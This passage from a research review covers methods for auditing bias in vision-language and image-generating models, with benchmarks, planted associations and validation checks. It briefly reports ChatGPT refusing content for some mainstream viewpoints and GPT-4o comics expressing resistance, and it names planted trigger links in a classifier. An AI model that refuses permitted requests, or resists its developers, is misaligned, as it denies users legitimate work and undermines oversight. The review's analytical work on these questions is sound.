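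This is good evidence that the decoder isn't the main source. It doesn't show that the association came from text, because VILA-U's language model also learned to produce pictures. We can't infer much from the probe result about whether the encoder is neutral, since an encoder can distinguish men from women and still associate women with nursing.

The team also trained VILA-U further on generated pictures with a balanced mix of people. The table shows the gender bias of VILA-U's drawings after each change.

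| Change to VILA-U | Gender bias in drawings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.89 |
| Prompt that asks for diversity | 0.56 |
| Training from pictures to text | 0.83 |
| Training from text to pictures | 0.27 |
| Training that also penalises a preference for either gender | 0.25 |

Training the model's understanding, from pictures to text, barely changed its drawings. Liu and colleagues suggest that bias in answers and bias in drawings may have different internal causes. However, this training taught the model to recognise people's gender and race, which needn't make its answers about nurses more balanced. The published scores cover only the drawings, so they don't show whether the training removed any bias from the model's understanding.

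### Where the drawings go wrong

*Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the fairness of understanding and drawing in seven unified models, using 52 occupations. One understanding score measures whether a model recognises occupations equally well across gender, age and skin tone. The corresponding drawing score measures whether neutral prompts produce a balanced mix of people. Harmon had the best understanding score but came sixth at drawing, while Janus-Pro came last at understanding and fifth at drawing. The rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.14, so the understanding score was a poor predictor of the drawing score among these models, though seven models are too few for a precise estimate.

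The two scores also measure different abilities. A model can recognise a female firefighter as reliably as a male one and still draw a man whenever the prompt doesn't specify gender.

Zhao and colleagues traced the problem in two of the models and found different causes. In BLIP3-o, the understanding components showed little bias, and the distortion arose in the layer that connects the language model to the image decoder. In Harmon, the main source was the image decoder, where small biases grew rapidly during the first ten steps of generation. Neither result matches the finding for VILA-U, but the three systems generate images differently, so there is no reason to expect the bias to arise in the same place.

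### Can models draw what they know?

An auditor needs to know how well a model's answers and drawings agree on ordinary facts before attributing a disagreement to bias. The benchmark in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, published in February 2026, has 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. For example, it can name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* or draw him. GPT-5-mini judged the responses and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200. Among the open models, the gap score, which runs from 0 to 100 and adjusts for task difficulty, ranged from 54.73 for OneCAT to 89.47 for OmniGen2.

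The world-knowledge results let us test whether a model's success in words is related to its success in pictures. If the two were independent, the share of questions it gets right both ways would equal the share it gets right in words multiplied by the share it gets right in pictures.

| Model | Right in words | Right in pictures | Both, if unrelated | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2% | 58.5% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
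| OmniGen2 | 86.2% | 35.5% | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| UniPic2 | 79.6% | 41.2% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| EMU3.5 | 60.1% | 58.3% | 35.1% | 47.7% |

For the first three models, a correct answer in words barely predicts whether the picture will be correct. Their near-perfect accuracy in words doesn't fully explain this, since OmniGen2's overlap could have ranged from 21.8% to 35.5%. UniPic2 and EMU3.5 are more consistent. Some of the failures are probably due to poor drawing skill, since a model may represent the right author internally and still draw an unrecognisable face.

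Further training that changed a model's answers or its drawings also had little effect on the other. The researchers trained three models on roughly 100 new or deliberately false facts, such as that a microwave oven is a rice cooker. When they trained BAGEL and OmniGen2 to give the false answers in words, the models' drawings hardly changed. Training Show-o to draw the false facts hardly changed its answers. This is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than the VILA-U experiment, because the researchers tested the same facts in both answers and drawings.

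Agreement has its own pitfalls. Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, broke 2,000 photographs down into more than 31,000 facts about objects, their attributes and their relations, such as a red car beside a bench. Each model answered questions about the photographs and also drew the scenes from written descriptions. For every fact f, the drawing gets a score g_f and the answer a score u_f, both between 0 and 1, and the measure of consistency is

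agreement = average over all facts of (1 − |g_f − u_f|)

A fact that scores 0.8 in the drawing and 0.4 in the answer contributes 0.6. A fact that is completely wrong in both contributes 1.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement, 0.706. Its drawings averaged 0.795 and its answers 0.740, so the agreement would still be about 0.64 if every fact were simply right or wrong and getting it right in one task were unrelated to getting it right in the other. MMaDA came third with 0.630, mostly because it was wrong in both tasks. When Wang and colleagues weighted the agreement by accuracy, MMaDA's score fell to 0.144. Similarly, if a model answers that a hairdresser is male and also draws a man, the match doesn't show that either output represents the workforce accurately.

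### Differences beyond gender

Even when a model only chooses between options, its answer can depend on whether they are written or shown as pictures. In *ValueGround* (2026), a Gemma model had to judge, for Brazil, whether a wife who earns more than her husband is almost certain to cause problems. It disagreed when the options were written, but when two pictures replaced the text, it chose the one that showed tension and discomfort. This is a single example, and a model may choose a picture of an unhappy couple for reasons unrelated to what it associates with marriage. The change resembles the sign reversals between names and photographs in embedding tests.

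Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, found political leanings in both ChatGPT's text and its images. The strength and direction of these leanings depended on the theme. ChatGPT also repeatedly refused to produce content for some mainstream viewpoints. An auditor who leaves out refusals may be comparing text on all themes with images on only some. A product like ChatGPT can also use different networks for text and images, in which case a difference between its text and its images isn't a disagreement within one model.

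In April 2025, Tan and eggsyntax reported on the forum LessWrong that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could generate both text and images, expressed more resistance and emotion in its comics than in its text. The comics could be the more honest output, but there are at least three other explanations for the difference.

Developers may have given the model less preference training on images than on text. Preference training rewards responses that people or other models rate highly, and it can teach a model to write about itself in a calm and neutral tone. If that tone hides an earlier tendency to express emotion, a version of the model from before this training should show more emotion in text too. That tendency could still come from science fiction in the training data.

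The conventions of comics may also be responsible for the effect. A comic needs a character and usually some conflict, so a calm robot that accepts every instruction would make a dull comic. An auditor could request a comic about a toaster whose owner wants to replace it. If the toaster protests too, the format explains much of the effect. The auditor could also request a written comic script and a plain diagram, to separate the influence of the format from that of drawing.

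The request may instead lead the model to adopt a different persona. It answers a direct question as an assistant, but when asked for a comic, it may write the part of a fictional AI. If so, instructions about the character should easily change the result, and the emotions should vary from one comic to the next. Reactions that stayed stable across formats and wordings would be harder to explain as role play.

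### When disagreement points to an error

Two correct audits can give very different numbers for the same association. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to "woman" for every ambiguous librarian. If it samples from that probability when it draws, about 60% of its librarians will be women. If it must name a gender and always gives its most probable answer, 100% of its answers will be "woman". If it can also answer "unknown", and that is more probable than either gender, 0% will be. An auditor who needs to predict the pictures the model will draw for a website should use the 60% figure.

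Two audits that disagree do conflict if they claim to measure the same quantity in the same place. If LALS and a gender probe score the same pictures of florists at the same layer, and one score leans female while the other leans male, at least one of them is wrong about the activations. The two measures can still correlate positively, because correlation compares only how they rank the pictures, so auditors also need to compare the signs of the scores.

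A faulty measurement can also create a disagreement. If the labeller mistakes women in the drawings for men more often than the reverse, as Face++ did in Lyu and colleagues' tests, a model whose answers and drawings are both balanced will seem to draw too many men.

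## How can an audit be validated when the true association is unknown?

No one knows exactly which concepts CLIP associates with nurses, so an audit's findings can't be checked against the truth. Comparing two audits doesn't show which one is right, and even if they agree, they may share an error. Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks. They run an audit on cases with a known answer and on negative controls, where it should find nothing. They repeat it, compare it with an independent method, use it to predict the model's behavior, and change the representation it identifies to see whether that behavior changes. They also plant associations in models and test whether the audit finds them.

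### Known answers and negative controls

*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) checks ViBEx against a known answer. ViBEx is a tool for exploring how a generator's pictures of, for example, women and men differ. The user types a description, and ViBEx uses CLIP to show how similar each picture is to it. The check used 50 photographs of men and 50 of women from FairFace, with the description "beard".

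CLIP's scores clearly separated the two groups, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of D = 0.653. D is the largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions, not the effect size d used in embedding tests. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Here, at the score where the gap was largest, the share of women below that score was about 65 percentage points higher than the share of men.

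The negative control compared 50 photographs of people labelled Latino with 50 of people labelled white, using the description "person", which should fit both groups equally well. The difference was not significant (D = 0.16, p = 0.548). This is weaker evidence than the beard result because, with 50 photographs per group, D has to reach about 0.27 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

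An audit can also pass an easy case and fail harder ones. In one set of generated pictures without any dark-skinned people, the picture that best matched "black person" was a silhouette. CLIP's scores for "doctor" and "nurse" also differed by gender in pictures that showed neither. The beard check doesn't detect such errors, but an auditor can catch them by looking at the highest-scoring pictures.

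### Repeating an audit on new pictures

Repeating an audit with different random starts, pictures and wordings shows whether the result depends on any one of these choices. It doesn't expose errors that recur in every run, such as a labeller mistaking men in scrubs for women.

Three experts used ViBEx to compare Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of women and men. Eschner and colleagues then generated 50 new pictures for each of 20 findings and used the FairFace classifier to count the men and women. The counts confirmed all four findings that came from generating pictures of the described person directly, although the experts had seen only five pictures for each. One of these findings was that the prompt "person" mostly produces men. The counts did not confirm most of the links with women that came from comparing pictures of women with pictures of men, such as "young" and "naked shoulders", though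 they did confirm "long hair" and "bright colours".

Some of these failures may not be errors, because the repeat measured something different. The experts had asked whether a description fits pictures of women better than pictures of men. The repeat measured how many women appear when the prompt contains the description. Suppose that Stable Diffusion 3 draws 80% men when the prompt doesn't specify gender, and that a feature is twice as common among its women as among its men. Women will make up a third of the people with that feature, which is less than half but well above the usual 20%. It is therefore fairer to compare this share with the share of women drawn for "person" than with half.

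*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) repeated an audit on a second dataset. Its method looks for unexpected associations in image search. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, a language model extracts the things mentioned, and the program compares how often each thing appears in the top results and in the whole collection. For the query "person", the model AIMV2 over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points in the face dataset FairFace and by 16.8 points in a second one, UTKFace. Of 15 associations that were significant in FairFace and testable in UTKFace, 14 had the same sign in both. This count slightly overstates the agreement, because it includes a link between "person" and shirts that shrank from 6.1 points to 0.4.

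Parent and colleagues conclude that the associations belong to the model. The captioner is another possible source, but they prove that its errors can't reverse the expected direction of a result:

Δ_observed = (α − β) Δ_true

Here Δ is the difference in frequency between the top results and the collection, α is the probability that a thing in the image appears in its caption, and β is the probability that a thing absent from the image appears in its caption. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.1, a true difference of 20 points is measured as 14 points.

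The proof assumes that α and β are the same for the top results as for the rest of the collection, which may be false. Suppose women make up half of the top results for "nurse" and half of the rest of the collection, but everyone in the top results wears scrubs and almost nobody else does. If the captioner mislabels a fifth of the men in scrubs as women, the measured share of women will be 60% in the top results and about 50% overall. The audit would then find an association that isn't there. Two other captioning models gave similar results, which makes such an error less likely, but captioners trained on similar web data could share it.

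### Other methods, predictions and interventions

Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Embedding scores and retrieval results correlate highly, but this is weak evidence because both are computed from the same cosine similarities. Human labels are more independent, so Lyu and colleagues' tests of gender detectors against human annotators are more convincing than a comparison of two detectors would be.

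Testing whether an audit's scores predict the model's behaviour shows whether they are useful. If embedding scores predict which job searches return mostly women, they are useful to a search company even if they partly reflect hospital backgrounds. An intervention tests whether the model uses what the audit found, but not whether the auditor named it correctly. Negative controls can also fail to reveal a wrong name. For example, LALS scores were near zero in scenes without people, but they changed when a worker wore pink.

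### Coloured digits and Waterbirds

Researchers plant an association by building a link into the training data, training a model on that data, and confirming from the model's errors that it learned the link. They then run the audit as if they didn't know the link was there.

Coloured digits are the simplest example. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) took MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and coloured the digits red or green so that colour predicted the label better than shape did. A model that ignored colour could be right at most 75% of the time, so ordinary training favours colour. In another version, each of the ten digits has its own colour in 95% of the training pictures. Researchers can recolour any digit to break the link and see whether the model's answer changes.

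Waterbirds is more realistic. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it from two existing photograph collections, one for the birds and one for the backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. *SwordBench* (2026) gives the number of training pictures in each group:

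| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the training set, about 95% of water birds appear against water and about 95% of land birds against land. In the test set, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the usual way was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background, so it had learned to rely on the background.

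The answer key is incomplete, however. The researchers know about the link they planted, but the photographs may contain others, such as a difference in size between waterbirds and landbirds, so an audit that also reports size isn't necessarily wrong. The key also applies only to models trained on these photographs. CLIP learned from the web, so its errors on Waterbirds show that it relies on backgrounds, but nobody knows the true strength of that association.

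### A gradient probe tested on planted links

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, used both datasets to test an audit that needs the correct class of each picture but no labels for the bias. They applied it to image classifiers, not vision-language models. For waterbirds, it works as follows:

1. The program cuts the pictures that the classifier labels as waterbirds into patches and records their activations in a late layer. It splits these activations into ten concepts, which can be present to some degree or absent but never negative.
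2. It collects the classifier's errors on held-out pictures, both the waterbirds it missed and the landbirds it mistook for waterbirds.
3. For each error, it moves the activations a in the direction that makes the right answer more likely: a′ = a − s∇L, where L is the classifier's loss and s the size of the step.
4. It records which concepts appear or disappear as a result.

The bias score of a concept is

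S = ½ (E_missed + E_mistaken)

E_missed is the share of missed waterbirds in which the concept appears, minus the share in which it disappears. E_mistaken is the share of the landbirds in which the concept disappears, minus the share in which it appears. A missed waterbird still has the shape of a waterbird, so the cue the classifier lacks is probably the water. If the water concept has an E_missed of 0.7 and an E_mistaken of 0.6, its score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept above 0.55 as a bias.

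They repeated the experiments with ten random seeds, training a new classifier each time. On Waterbirds, they reliably found a concept that consisted mostly of background, often dense vegetation or open water. A concept for autumn leaves appeared in about half of the runs, and one for coasts in about a fifth. At those rates, three runs would have an 88% chance of finding the leaves at least once but only a 49% chance of finding the coast. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the classifiers. To measure the instability of the audit itself, an auditor would have to repeat it on a single classifier.

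The method failed more consistently on the coloured digits. The planted colour of nine was grey, and the method never found a bias for that class in any of the ten runs, whichever of the three sets of audit pictures they used. They suggest that the classifier treats grey as the default and doesn't encode it strongly. Similarly, if a model treats men as the default kind of person, "male" may not appear as a separate concept, and a gender audit using this method could miss the association.

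The method also missed other digits in individual runs. It flagged an average of 4.9 concepts per classifier when the audit pictures had the same bias as the training data. There were ten planted links, so a typical run could have found a separate concept for at most about half of them.

As a negative control, they trained classifiers on digits whose colours were unrelated to their labels. They conclude that the method doesn't report biases that aren't there, because no concept scored above 0.7. But at their own threshold of 0.55, it still flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per classifier, depending on the audit pictures. These concepts had almost no correlation with colour, so the method didn't report a false colour bias. An auditor who didn't know the true associations would still have one or two false alarms to investigate per classifier.

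Interventions gave mixed results too. Suppressing the flagged concepts on Waterbirds raised accuracy in the worst group from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing random concepts lowered it slightly. On the coloured digits, suppression didn't consistently help and sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy, even though the flagged concepts matched the planted colours. The suggested explanation is that the colours were entangled with the shapes of the digits. An audit can evidently find the right association without isolating it well enough to remove it.

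### Concepts added by fine-tuning

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, planted whole concepts in image generators. People share fine-tuned diffusion models online, often without documenting which celebrities or cartoon characters they added. The audit, called PAIA, tests for a given concept without generating any pictures. It adds noise to a few existing pictures of, say, Pikachu, and has both the fine-tuned model and its base model predict that noise ε:

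calibrated error = ‖ε_fine-tuned − ε‖² − ‖ε_base − ε‖²

The value should be lower if the fine-tuned model has learned Pikachu, because the model predicts the noise better relative to the base model. The prompt has more influence in the noisier half of the process, so PAIA uses the base model's weights there in the layers that take the prompt as input. This makes the result less sensitive to a badly chosen prompt. A program trained on the errors for unrelated pictures then tests whether the errors for Pikachu are unusual.

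The controlled test covered 320 models with known content. In models with ordinary trigger words, the words that make a model draw the added concept, PAIA was 92% accurate for both celebrities and cartoon characters. The best methods that generated and classified pictures reached 75% and 79%. On 690 models from the sharing site Civitai, PAIA was 93–97% accurate, depending on the category. Many of its errors involved closely related concepts, such as different characters from the same film.

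These figures come from tests with equal numbers of present and absent concepts, but real searches are rarely so balanced. For celebrities, PAIA detected 94% of the concepts that were present and falsely flagged about 10% of those that were absent. If only 100 of 10,000 models contained a certain celebrity, PAIA would find about 94 of them but also flag about 1,000 others. An auditor who tests thousands of word pairs to find a few real associations would face the same problem.

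PAIA detects whether a model has learned a concept, not whether it links two concepts. It also needs the base model for comparison. If Stable Diffusion learned to associate nurses with women in its original training, there is no earlier version without that association.

### Do planted links resemble learned ones?

The way researchers plant a concept can affect the result as much as the audit method does. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned models with trigger words unrelated to the concept. Their simplest comparison method uses an automatic caption as the prompt and classifies the resulting pictures. On celebrities, it was right 53% of the time with ordinary trigger words and 75% with unrelated ones. Because the method was the same in both cases, they attribute the improvement to stronger memorisation in the models.

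*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a related problem in 33 language models with planted facts or behaviours. Subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, such as cake baking, even when the input was unrelated web text. Mixing other data into the fine-tuning set mostly removed this signal. An audit that compares a model with its base may therefore do much better on a narrowly fine-tuned test model than on one with more varied training.

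Even strong planted links can be hard to find. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 links in an image classifier, including one that made it label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. They synthesised images with nine methods and asked people to choose the trigger from eight options. No single method raised people's accuracy above 50%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method worked for triggers that changed a picture's whole style, although these triggers produced the planted label in 82–100% of cases. Casper and colleagues warn that real associations may be much harder to find, because planted ones tend to be unusually strong. Failing to find a strong planted link is therefore more informative about an audit than finding one.

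Gender is also more diffuse than a forest background. It is spread over the whole face, and the method looks at small patches. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the misleading cue, the concepts Vitry and colleagues flagged correlated only weakly with gender. They showed features such as hair length, lips and eye make-up. Suppressing these concepts raised accuracy in the worst group from 43.4% to 53.8%. Suppressing random concepts gave an average of 45.4%, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

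Real data can contain several misleading cues at once. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models and found that the benefit of scale faded as biases became more complex. With several biased attributes, the correlation was 0.05, which was not significant. A conclusion from Waterbirds alone, which has a single planted cue, might not hold for photographs of nurses, where gender, clothes, age and setting vary together.

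Researchers can also study links that models learned naturally. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected such links from existing multiple-choice benchmarks and verified them with counterfactual tests and two human annotators. This avoids artificially strong links, but the collection depends on GPT-4o, which the researchers used in the early steps, and can't include links that nobody noticed.

A more realistic planted test would train several CLIP models on web data in which women make up, say, 50%, 70% or 90% of the people in one occupation. An audit should rank the models in that order, and researchers could see how small a difference it detects. They could also plant an indirect link by changing who appears with cockpits but not who appears as a pilot. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' experiments with balanced data show that such training is feasible, though expensive.

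### Which checks have the audits passed?

The table shows how the five audit families fare on the seven checks. Search audits count as embedding comparisons because they rank pictures by cosine similarity. PAIA fits none of the families, so it has no column. A pass applies only to the case named in the cell, and "not tried" means none of the studies named so far ran the check.

| Check | Comparing embeddings | Optimised images | Activations | Generated pictures | Training-data counts |
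|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Mixed: race result changed with new photographs | Passed: different random starts | Mixed: some concepts in only a fifth of runs | Failed: different prompt wordings | Passed: 12 CLIP models |
| Known answer | Passed: flowers and insects, beards | Mixed: male nurses passed, nationalities failed | Passed: visible gender | Passed: gender labels | Passed: gender labels |
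| Negative control | Passed: shuffled groups | Unclear: "a beautiful landscape" | Mixed: LALS passed, gradient probe gave false alarms | Not tried | Not tried |
| Independent method | Passed: human judgements of videos | Failed: comparison with photographs in a classifier | Mixed: moderate agreement between LALS and a probe | Failed: attractiveness scores | Failed: gender counts from captions alone |
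| Prediction of behaviour | Mixed: passed for image search, inconsistent after further training | Mixed: less helpful than photographs | Mixed: some female-leaning activations, mostly male answers | Measures behaviour directly | Mixed: passed for gender, inconclusive for race |
| Intervention | Failed: no consistent effect on applications of word embeddings | Not tried | Mixed: class averages passed, probe directions often failed | Doesn't apply | Passed: retraining on balanced data |
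| Planted association | Passed: one search audit | Mostly failed: image classifier | Mixed: backgrounds found, grey nine missed | Mixed: added celebrities and characters | Not tried |
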